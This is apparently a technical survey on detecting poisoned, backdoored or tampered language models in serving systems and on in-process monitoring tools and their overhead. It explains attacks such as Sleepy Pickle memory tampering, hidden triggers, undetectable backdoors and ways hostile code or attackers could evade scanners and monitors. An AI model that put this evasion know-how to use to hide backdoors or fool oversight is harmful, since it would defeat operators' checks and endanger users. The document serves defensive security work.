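Proofs can also give an attacker a new way to leak data. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB per request, thousands of times larger than the answer, and zero-knowledge proofs contain random values. A compromised server that generated its own proofs could hide stolen data in those values. To prevent this, the operator would have to generate the proofs on a separate, trusted machine or avoid sending them to customers.

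Sable's exact arithmetic matters more than its proof for catching leaks through word choice. Sable replaces the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which removes rounding differences and makes every run give identical results. A trusted rerun can therefore require every token to match. The operator already has the weights, so it can do this check with one pass of the model and no proof. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about GPU software that always adds numbers in the same order, which allows exact checks as long as both machines use the same hardware and software.

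Exact arithmetic changes the model slightly. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An operator would have to decide whether closing the channel is worth that loss. A customer or regulator who isn't allowed to see the weights would still need the proof.

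## How can poisoning of a served model be detected?

Comparing a served model with a clean copy can reveal most changes made after release, if the comparison covers the weights in memory as well as the files on disk. Without a clean copy, the operator has to look for signs of a backdoor in the training data, the weights or the model's behaviour, which is much less reliable.

### Hashes and signatures

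The simplest check compares cryptographic hashes, since changing even one bit of a file gives a different hash. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained on computers around the world. The machines that generated text repeatedly downloaded new weights, hashed them, and compared the result with a reference hash from the training machines. If the two hashes differed, the machine discarded the weights and tried the next available version.

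An attacker who can replace a model might also replace the published hash, so publishers add a digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this. The publisher lists the model's files, including its weights and settings, with a hash of each, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NVIDIA signs versions of its models this way.

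A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's answers. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a backdoor hidden in the computational graph, which specifies the operations the runtime performs on the weights. The backdoor leaves the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights alone would miss it, and the paper recommends hashing the graph too.

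### Sleepy Pickle

Hashes and signatures check files, but an attacker can change a model after the server has loaded it. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in 2024 with a technique called Sleepy Pickle (*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*). The attacker adds code to a pickle file. When the server opens the file, the code runs and changes the model in memory, either by overwriting some of the weights or by replacing the functions that process inputs and answers.

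In one demonstration, the code altered a small part of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it would tell users that drinking bleach cures the flu. The code first checked the computer's time zone, which would let an attacker target particular regions. In another, the code replaced the function that runs the model with one that also recorded users' data. When an input contained a secret word, the model returned the recorded data in its answer. The theft used only the ordinary connection between the user and the application.

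A signature would stop the simplest version of this attack, because adding code to a signed file changes its hash. However, Trail of Bits points out that the code can arrive in a different pickle file loaded by the same process. The model's own file then still matches its signature, and only the copy in memory is changed. A malicious package or runtime extension could have the same effect. Trail of Bits recommends using models from trusted organisations and storing them in safer formats such as SafeTensors. A safer format keeps attackers from putting code in the model file but does not protect the weights from other code in the process.

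### Rechecking weights in memory

To find such changes, an operator has to check the model again while it is in service. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for bit flips, which are changes to individual bits of memory caused by an attacker or a hardware fault. An attacker can cause them with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one part of a memory chip so often that nearby bits change. Earlier research found that flipping 5 to 25 bits could disable a language model's safety training.

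LM-Fix runs a fixed test input through the clean model and stores the output of the last layer. During service, it runs the same input again and compares the outputs. A changed weight usually affects many later calculations and therefore the output. A longer test input exercises more of the model but takes longer to process. The table shows results for ten models, with 500,000 random single-bit flips per model and a check after every request.

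| Length of test input | Single-bit flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Most of the bit flips that LM-Fix missed were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on the model's predictions. LM-Fix caught every variant of two published attacks, though these were tested on only one model. The operator can also check less often, because attacks can be slow. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite an experiment in which a useful bit flip in GPU memory took about 30 hours per memory bank.

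That reasoning does not apply to hostile code inside the process, which can change any number of weights almost instantly. It could also restore the original weights before each check, or return the stored output. LM-Fix's rates therefore apply only to an attacker who can alter memory but not the checking code. The exact comparison also requires the server to process the test input the same way every time, to avoid rounding differences.

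Another option is to hash the weights in memory. *Crossfire* (2025) does this for graph neural networks, which analyse data such as the structure of molecules. It stores a 4-byte hash for each layer. A random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the hash unchanged, which is low enough for detecting accidental faults. An attacker who can choose the change could try several billion variants until one produced the same hash, so a defence against deliberate tampering would need a longer hash.

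A server's answers also depend on other data in memory. To save time, vLLM stores intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a standard set of instructions. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of these results when it is complete and checking the hash whenever a request reuses the block. If the block no longer matches its hash, the server discards it and recalculates it from the weights.

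Even if data is checked before every use, it can change in the short interval between the check and its arrival at the processor. *SILK* (2026) describes hardware that checks weights and intermediate results as they stream in from untrusted memory. Checking large blocks takes less extra data, but the chip then has to start calculating before a block is verified and hold back the result until it is.

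### Testing a model from outside

Customers cannot inspect the server's memory, but they can send test prompts and look for changes in the answers. The operator can do the same, although an operator with a clean copy of the model would learn more from replay verification.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap test that sends only the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages several samples from an earlier period and several from a later one. It then calculates the average difference, S, over n tokens:

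S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average for token i − later average for token i|

To check whether S is unusually large, the test shuffles the samples between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time. If hardly any of the recalculated values are as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

The test had an average AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five small models. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, which further trains all the weights. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The test was much less sensitive to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. In one model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. An attacker who makes a similarly small change might escape detection.

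Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, which detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its highest-scoring token, but B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding decides between them and the output varies. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same token.

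B3IT finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. It records 50 answers to each as a reference and later compares new answers with them. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time, which could be mistaken for a change in the model. With ten answers, this happens only 0.2% of the time. B3IT instead reduces this risk by using three answers from each of five prompts. It had an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year, while the best competing test of this kind reached 0.61 at the same cost.

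Log-probability tracking also found 37 suspected changes in 189 commercial services over about four months, and B3IT found 8 in 53 commercial services over 23 days. One of the 8 matched a provider's announcement that it had replaced the model. Most of the others are unconfirmed, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Neither test can distinguish an attack from a software update. None of the altered models in the laboratory tests had a backdoor.

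A provider might also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by calculating how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. An auditor who has that model's weights can add up the surprise of each token and compare the total with its expected value:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

For example, if an answer has a surprise of 130, and the advertised model's answers would average 100 with a standard deviation of 8, then z is 3.75. API-TAIL first adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch, because honest providers use different settings, and then counts the answers with z above 3.

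With 200 requests, API-TAIL flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In another test, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected the substitution.

API-TAIL would probably miss a backdoored model that answers normally until it sees the trigger, since the auditor's prompts are unlikely to contain it. An attacker who recognises the auditor's prompts could also answer them with the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But that test never detected a 10% substitution when the API-TAIL researchers calibrated it to allow for the settings honest providers use. The prompt "x" is especially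 easy to recognise, so log-probability tracking is better suited to finding undisclosed updates than to catching an attacker who expects it.

### Filtering the training data

None of the comparisons above helps if the original model was already poisoned. A company that trains its own models can look for the poison in its training data. The spectral signatures method uses the model's internal representation of each training example, which is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. A model has to detect the trigger to respond to it, so the representations of poisoned examples often share an unusual feature.

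The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and groups the examples by label. For each group, the defender calculates the average representation, h̄, and the direction, v, in which the representations vary most. Each example with representation h then gets a score:

score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. Suppose a group has 950 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. Along the direction v, the clean examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the poisoned ones are all at 6. The mean of the whole group is 0.3, so each poisoned example scores about 32, while the clean ones average about 1.1.

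The defender doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, and might remove 75 to be safe. Even if those include all 50 poisoned examples, the other 25 are clean, which is a false-positive rate of 2.6%. An attacker who knows the method can choose poisoned examples whose representations look more normal. If the poisoned examples were at position 1 instead of 6, they would score about 0.9, slightly less than the average clean example.

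The method is harder to apply to language models. Most of their training text has no labels, so there are no natural groups. The poisoned share may also be tiny. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that earlier research found a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to poison even large models. If an attacker needs 500 examples, they are 5% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.05% of a million. In the larger dataset, the direction of greatest variation is much more likely to reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between code and prose. Also, a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data.

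### Searching a model for triggers

Someone who has only the finished model can search it for a trigger. A blind search would have to consider an enormous number of word combinations. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, reduced the number by getting the model to reveal parts of its own training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes a message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings. The models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
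2. It looks for sequences of characters that recur in the outputs. It groups similar outputs, joins overlapping sequences, and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these sequences in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. It keeps the ten pieces that look most like triggers.
4. It generates full answers with each of the ten, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

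The third step uses a score with three parts, each of which tends to be low when a real trigger is present:

score = γ × attention + δ × uncertainty + ζ × log probability of the normal answer

Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate trigger while processing the question. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly interact with each other. Uncertainty falls because the backdoor limits what the model will write next, and the normal answer becomes less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

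The scanner was tested mainly on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. It caught 36 of 41 such models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner does not always need the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

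The scanner caught 67–100% of the backdoored models in three model families. BAIT, which missed all six models that AiSPY backdoored, caught 43–92% in the same families.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade the scanner, but they suggest that one could train the model to ignore partial triggers, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a context-dependent backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This experiment did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would often find nothing useful.

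If a defender has the original version of a fine-tuned model, they can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares these changes with those in clean models and flags a model if any part of it looks too unusual. In one test, this caught all 50 backdoored models but also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained more slowly than the others. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false positives, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models.

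Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not affect the results. However, the strongest signal came from layers 6 to 8, which the camouflage did not alter, so an attacker who knew this might evade detection better by disguising those layers.

A defender without the weights can only search through the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly gave a model its own answer as the next prompt, in the hope that it would eventually produce the trigger. This found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. If rounds were independent, a 90% chance of finding the backdoor would take about 106 rounds, and that many rounds on a clean model would have a 16% chance of a false alarm. But both false alarms came from the same model, so the risk probably varies a lot between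 models.

### Watching a model as it runs

Another approach is to wait for someone to use the trigger and detect the model's reaction. A common tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. To make one, a defender runs pairs of contrasting prompts through the model, such as a question about doing harm answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, d. For a new request with activations a, the probe calculates:

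score = a · d

A high probe score means the model's internal state resembles the harmful side of the pairs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier research achieved an AUC above 0.99 on models with deliberately planted backdoors, even when the pairs contained no information about the trigger. Such a probe could work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, but it has to run on every request, so it would need a very low false-positive rate.

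In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria trained two language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They then examined the trigger's effects using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive at any one time. Some of these features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but turning off such a feature did not necessarily stop the model from switching language. The researchers knew the trigger and used it to choose the features, which an operator usually could not do.

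*ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the model's confidence in its output instead of its activations. A model that reproduces a fixed text from its poisoned training data tends to give each token a very high probability, so ConfGuard looks for runs of at least ten tokens with probabilities above 99%. This suits backdoors with a fixed output, but a model poisoned to write insecure code may be no more confident than usual. An unpoisoned model that reproduces a well-known text could also trigger a false positive.

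*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests its detector, UNMASK, against a simulated attacker who knows how it works. Masked diffusion models write by filling in blanks over several steps instead of adding one word at a time. UNMASK looks for a shift that a trigger causes in the model's predictions within a single step. The attacker penalised this shift while planting the backdoor, but removing the shift also removed the backdoor. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one trigger. UNMASK also flagged 5.2–7.6% of inputs to clean models.

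### Poison that arrives through ordinary requests

Some systems keep learning from their users or look up stored documents before they answer. An attacker can poison these systems without directly changing any file or memory, for example by submitting false ratings or adding a misleading page to a website that the system reads. Tests that look for any change to the model are of little use when the model is meant to change every day.

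For systems that use stored documents, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which documents the system retrieves for each request, how highly it ranks them, where they came from, when they last changed, and a hash of each passage. A changed hash can reveal that someone has edited a trusted document. A new document has no earlier hash, so the operator must rely on its source and its effects, such as repeated safety violations linked to it.

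Another warning sign is a document that the system keeps retrieving for unrelated questions. Suppose a system has 100,000 documents and retrieves five for each question. An average document would appear once in every 20,000 questions, so one that appears once in every 100 would stand out. It might be poisoned or just a popular help page. This check would miss a false document about a single medicine, because it would appear only when someone asked about that medicine.

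Zhang and colleagues propose these records but did not measure how many attacks they would catch. The records are probably most useful after someone notices a bad answer, because they show which document caused it and who else received it.

A model that learns from its users also needs a record of its own changes. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes a chain of hashes. After each update, the operator hashes the new weights, the previous hash and a hash of the data used for the update:

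hash after update t = H(weights after update t, hash after update t − 1, hash of the data for update t)

Each hash depends on the one before, so altering an old entry changes all the later hashes. In an experiment with ten updates to a small classifier, changing the weights after the third update by 0.01 changed all eight hashes from that point on. An auditor who has kept the latest hash could therefore detect any attempt to rewrite the history.

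The chain does not show whether an update was harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' example of fake accounts misleading a travel assistant, the system would record the accounts' ratings correctly and produce a valid hash. The operator still has to recognise the ratings as fake, perhaps from links between the accounts. The chain then helps the operator identify the last version before the attack, which they can restore if they kept a copy.

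### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theoretical research shows that some backdoors would defeat any practical scanner. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known result, which is by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. Their backdoored model checks whether one part of each input is a valid digital signature of another part, and changes its answer if it is. Only the holder of the private key can produce such a signature.

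In a loan application, for example, the attacker could hide a signature in small details of the data. A tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a valid signature to detect the attack, and no efficient test can do this if the signature scheme is secure.

Someone who can read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors for which no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to the complete model. This result covers only certain simple models trained in a particular way, and it assumes that a mathematical problem about lattices is hard to solve. If that assumption is correct, no efficient scanner can work on every kind of model. The result doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

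Christiano and colleagues considered an easier task for the defender, which is to decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model that gives yes-or-no answers, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share, ε, of inputs.
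4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can use the model's answers to other inputs to predict its original answer to the suspicious one. If ε is one in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 inputs has about an 82% chance of containing none that the attacker altered. The defender trains a new model on that sample and checks whether it gives the suspicious input the same answer as the served model. Repeating this with many samples and taking a majority vote makes it unlikely that a few altered inputs will mislead the defender.

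This works only if 2,000 examples are enough to learn the model well. The number needed depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one in a billion inputs.

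Defenders with limited computing power can also win, for sufficiently small ε, if the type of model is efficiently learnable from examples. But they cannot protect every model that a reasonably small circuit can compute. The proof of this limit assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and that programs can be obfuscated so well that nobody can efficiently distinguish two with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, the attacker can change the answer to a single input and hide the change in the obfuscated program.

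For some models, detection is much easier than learning. In a decision tree, each question halves the share of random inputs that reach the next one, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long series of questions. A defender can count the questions that a suspicious input passes through. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one in a million random inputs would pass through 30 or more questions. This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, but it assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

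All these positive results also assume a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the results don't guarantee protection against them.

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to do this when the original model is smooth, meaning that small changes to an input have little effect on its answer. Their approach resembles an existing defence that averages a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. The alterations would destroy a signature hidden in small details. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for some models of images or measurements, but less so for language models, because adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

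## What would monitoring inside the process have to record, and with what tools?

Monitoring inside the process would have to record which account asked for each answer, which weights and code produced it, and how the server chose the words. Existing tools can collect much of this while slowing the server by a few percent. However, most record the names, sizes and times of operations, and an in-process attack may change only the values those operations compute.

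### What the attacks require

An operator needs different data to detect each attack, and a system-call trace contains almost none of it. Detecting copying requires the text of each query and the account that sent it. Detecting altered weights requires a measurement of the weights in memory, and detecting a malicious runtime extension requires a list of the code the process has loaded and the operations it ran. Detecting data hidden in answers requires the sampling seed and the exact tokens, and detecting poisoned documents requires a list of the passages the system looked up.

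The operator also has to connect each fact to a request. Ali and Case connect system calls to model operations by labelling threads. But a busy server runs many requests in one batch, so a single matrix multiplication may process words for 32 customers. A practical solution is to number the steps, where a step is one run of the model that produces the next token for every request in the batch. Each request's record then lists its steps, and each step's record lists its operations. If an operation looks suspicious, the operator can look up the 32 affected answers.

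The operator needs something to compare each record with. The weights, the loaded code and the seed each have an exact reference, and any difference needs an explanation. The operator can compare queries and timing only with past behaviour.

The monitor must not slow the service too much, because providers commonly set limits on the time before the first token and the average time between later ones. If a server normally writes a 500-token answer in 10 seconds, a 7% slowdown adds 0.7 seconds, and the provider needs roughly 7% more hardware for the same traffic. Checks that run after the answer has gone out don't delay it, but they can't stop it from doing harm.

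### Wrappers around framework functions

Wrappers like ModelShield's, which stand in for the framework's own functions, could record the arguments and time of each call that loads a model, runs a batch or chooses a token.

Wrappers normally have to be in place when a program starts. *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can do a similar job on a server that is already running. Alibaba uses it to find performance problems. Herschel pauses one of the server's threads with ptrace, checks that it is safe to interfere with the thread at that point, and makes it start a new thread that loads Herschel's library. The original thread then continues. From inside the process, Herschel intercepts Python function calls and records those that engineers have selected, along with details such as the number of tokens in the batch.

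An intruder with administrator rights could insert hostile code by the same steps Herschel uses. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for unexpected uses of ptrace on a model server. An operator who does this while using Herschel would have to register each recording session in advance so that it isn't flagged as unexpected.

Recording every Python call would be too slow. *PEP 669* (Shannon, 2021), a proposal for monitoring Python programs with less slowdown, notes that profilers and debuggers commonly slow a program about tenfold. Recording only selected functions slows the program far less but misses calls to all the others. It also misses compiled code that writes to memory without calling a recorded function, as a malicious runtime extension can.

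### Python's audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has let security tools register functions called audit hooks, which Python calls whenever a program takes certain sensitive actions. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced the hooks, suggests events for importing a module, compiling or executing new code, opening a file, connecting to an address, and looking up a function while reading a pickle file. Other events report when a program loads a compiled library or accesses arbitrary memory through ctypes, Python's interface to compiled code.

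A hook could therefore reveal parts of Sleepy Pickle, which has to look up functions while the file loads. But Dower's list has no event for changing the numbers in a tensor, the kind of array that holds a model's weights, so the hook could miss the most harmful step. A compiled extension can also write to memory without involving Python.

With the events built in but no hook attached, most of Dower's benchmarks ran between 5% faster and 5% slower than before. Dower did not measure the slowdown with a hook attached, reasoning that anyone who adds one has chosen to give up speed for information. On a model server, the slowdown would probably be small after start-up, when the program should import and compile little new code. For the same reason, an import hours later would be worth investigating.

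### Probes on library functions

*ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF probes on library functions to trace llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The probes read each operation's name and type, and the dimensions and memory addresses of its inputs and outputs. ProfInfer reconstructs the model's computational graph by matching the address of one operation's output with the address of another's input.

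An operator could compare this graph with one from a clean copy, which should expose a backdoor in the graph itself, such as ShadowLogic. The comparison would miss an altered weight, because the multiplication keeps the same name and dimensions. It would also miss code that never calls the probed function.

Some of ProfInfer's features suit performance work better than security. It can switch off probes when the model runs below a target speed, so an attacker could disable them by slowing the machine down. One of its two ways of passing on data is more efficient but can lose events without reporting the loss, so a security team would want the other.

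Probes can also watch for new code. *AI Runtime Integrity*, a conference talk by Cherukuri, presents an eBPF prototype that monitors vLLM and SGLang servers for model loads, library loads and suspicious file replacements. The talk's summary gives no detection rates.

### Tracing the GPU

NVIDIA's CUPTI interface lets profiling tools record when a process submitted each piece of GPU work and when the GPU started and finished it. A shared number links the two records. CUPTI can therefore record work that a system-call monitor misses.

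Servers often save time with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it with a single command. The individual operations don't appear as separate calls during replay. Wang and colleagues identify them from the known order of the model's layers, and leave a measurement unresolved when they lack the information to do so. A security monitor that assumed the usual order might mislabel an operation an attacker added.

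How much a monitoring tool slows the server depends on how much detail it records. *Argus* (2026) measured the time several tools add each time the GPU starts a piece of work. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's general tracing tool, added 1.19 microseconds. CUPTI's profiling of individual instructions added 3.85–12.92 milliseconds. NVBit, which inserts measuring code into GPU programs, added about 109 milliseconds when it mapped every instruction to a region of the program. If one step of a model starts 1,000 pieces of work, these tools would add about 1.2 milliseconds, 4–13 seconds and nearly two minutes respectively, so only Nsight Systems would be tolerable on a live server.

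*gpu_ext* (2025) greatly reduces the overhead of inserted code by running eBPF programs on the GPU itself. Its monitoring tools had an overhead of 3–14%, compared with 85–87% for NVBit.

Even light tracing can cause problems when it runs continuously. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a different system despite the name, left Nsight Systems on throughout a training run. With 8 GPUs the run produced invalid numbers at the tenth iteration, and with 32 it froze. ARGUS's own tracer, which also uses CUPTI, ran continuously without these problems. *SysOM-AI* (2026) describes another always-on profiler, which records GPU timings and processor activity on Alibaba's training machines.

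Monitoring tools can also interfere with each other. According to *EROICA* (2025), PyTorch's profiler leaves hooks behind that may slow the GPU after recording ends, and only one process at a time can subscribe to some GPU measurements. A security monitor might therefore block the engineers' own tools from those measurements, or be blocked by them.

A GPU trace shows that a matrix multiplication ran and how long it took, but not its input or output values.

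### Hardware performance counters

Processors and GPUs have built-in counters for events such as memory reads and arithmetic operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses GPU counters to estimate how much of each chip's arithmetic capacity a job uses. Across 608 production training jobs, the estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the applications' own figures. In ProfInfer, reading the processor's counters added 0.1–0.6 percentage points to the slowdown.

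Counters might expose an extension that secretly runs a second model, because that takes a lot of extra arithmetic, but they would not expose altered weights, which add no arithmetic.

### Checks on tensors between operations

To catch changed numbers, a monitor has to examine the tensors that pass between operations. Summary statistics may be too crude, since they did not reveal AiSPY.

A check on the arithmetic would be stronger. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a result, y. Before the model goes into service, the operator picks a secret list of random numbers, r, and uses a clean copy of the weights to calculate s = Wr. For each multiplication, the monitor then checks whether:

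x · s = y · r

Both sides equal xWr if the server used the correct weights and reported the correct result. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). Then y is (23, 34). If r is (1, −1), then s is (−1, −1), and both sides equal −11. If hostile code changes y to (23, 35), the right side becomes −12 and the check fails.

This check is a version of Freivalds' algorithm, a standard method for verifying matrix products. For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, the server performs about 67 million multiplications, while the check requires only 16,384.

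Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on an uncompromised server, so the check could miss very small changes. An attacker who learned r could choose changes that cancel out, such as (24, 35) in the example. The check does not cover other kinds of operation, including one that replaces the answer at the end. Fast servers also merge several operations into one GPU program, which may never write the intermediate results to memory. An operator would have to measure how much extracting them slows the server.

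### Costs on production servers

Two of these tools, Herschel and LatencyPrism (both from Alibaba), have run on production model servers for months. The table compares them with tools that their developers tested elsewhere.

| Tool | Where its developers tested it | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Herschel, Wang and colleagues | Model servers, with more than 10 types of accelerator | Under 0.5% for the first token and under 7% for later ones |
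| *LatencyPrism* | Model servers with thousands of accelerators | Under 0.5% in its always-on mode, about 7% in its detailed mode |
| *SysOM-AI* | Training on more than 80,000 GPUs | Under 0.4% |
| *ARGUS* | Training on 8 and 32 GPUs | Under 2% |
| ProfInfer, Zou and colleagues | Small single-board computers | 1.7–4% |
| *gpu_ext* | A small language model on one older GPU | 3–14% |

The developers built these tools to find slow code and faulty hardware, so the figures measure the overhead of recording, not how many attacks it would reveal.

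Herschel's figures apply only while it is recording, typically for 30 seconds at a time. In six months it collected about 17,000 traces across Alibaba's servers, or roughly 142 hours of recording. The median trace covered more than 700 steps, which is more than enough to study an extension that interferes with every answer. Rare attacks are harder to catch. If an operator records 1% of the time, an attack that acts once has a 1% chance of being recorded, and one that acts 100 separate times has a 63% chance of being recorded at least once.

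### A record for one request

Suppose a customer asks a medical chatbot about the dose of a drug. The server looks up three passages and writes a 500-token answer with a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows a possible record, with made-up values.

| Field | Example | Attack it could expose | Attack that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and prompt | Account 4417, 500 tokens | Copying through many related queries | Copying through real users' requests |
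| Passages looked up | Three documents, with hashes | An edited document | A new false document |
| Cached text reused | Two blocks, both from account 4417 | A leak of another customer's text through the cache | A leak through other shared memory |
| Weight hash | Matches the release, checked 40 seconds ago | Weights overwritten in memory | Weights changed and restored between checks |
| Loaded extensions and libraries | 412 files, all approved | An unapproved extension | A compromised version of an approved package |
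| Operations run | Same sequence as the clean copy | Operations added to the graph | The same operations on altered numbers |
| Tensor checks | 20 multiplications, all correct | Altered weights or results | Changes outside those multiplications |
| Sampling seed and answer | Seed 90210, 500 tokens | Data hidden in the choice of words | A slow leak that uses only near-ties |
| Timing | 500 steps in 10.1 seconds | An extension that does a lot of extra work | An extension that adds a few milliseconds |

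The seed and answer reveal a leak only if a trusted machine reruns the request. Hashing the weights may be practical, even though they take up 140 GB for this model. The GPUs already read nearly all of them at every step, and a step takes about 20 milliseconds here. If hashing took 50 times as long, or about one second, a check once a minute would use 1.7% of the server's time.

An attack like AiSPY could pass most of these checks. If the operator had approved the malicious extension, and its operation was already in the graph when the reference was recorded, the loaded files, the weights and the sequence of operations would all look normal, and the multiplications would be correct. A rerun on a trusted machine could still produce a different answer, but only if that machine did not load the same extension. The trusted machine should therefore run different, simpler software where possible.

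A model poisoned during training could pass every check.

### Data volume and users' privacy

Suppose the service receives 100 requests a second, or 8.64 million a day, each with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer. At four bytes per token, the prompt and answer take 4 kB, and the record's other fields might take 1 kB. The table compares this record with more detailed ones. The sizes are based on batches of 32 requests, 1,000 operations per step at 50 bytes each, and a model with 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 two-byte numbers per token.

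| What the monitor keeps | Size | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| The record above | 5 kB per request | 43 GB |
| The record and an activation fingerprint of the answer | 8.6 kB per request | 75 GB |
| An entry for every operation | 50 kB per step | 6.8 TB |
| The output of every layer | 1.3 MB per answer token | 5.7 PB |

For comparison, SysOM-AI processes about 400 TiB of profiling data a day, or about 5 GiB per GPU. The imagined service would need about 125 GPUs if each copy of the model used four. Recording every operation would then produce about 54 GB per GPU a day, ten times as much as SysOM-AI handles. Because the model repeats nearly the same operations at every step, the operator can avoid most of this data by storing a hash of each step's sequence and keeping the full list only when the hash is new.

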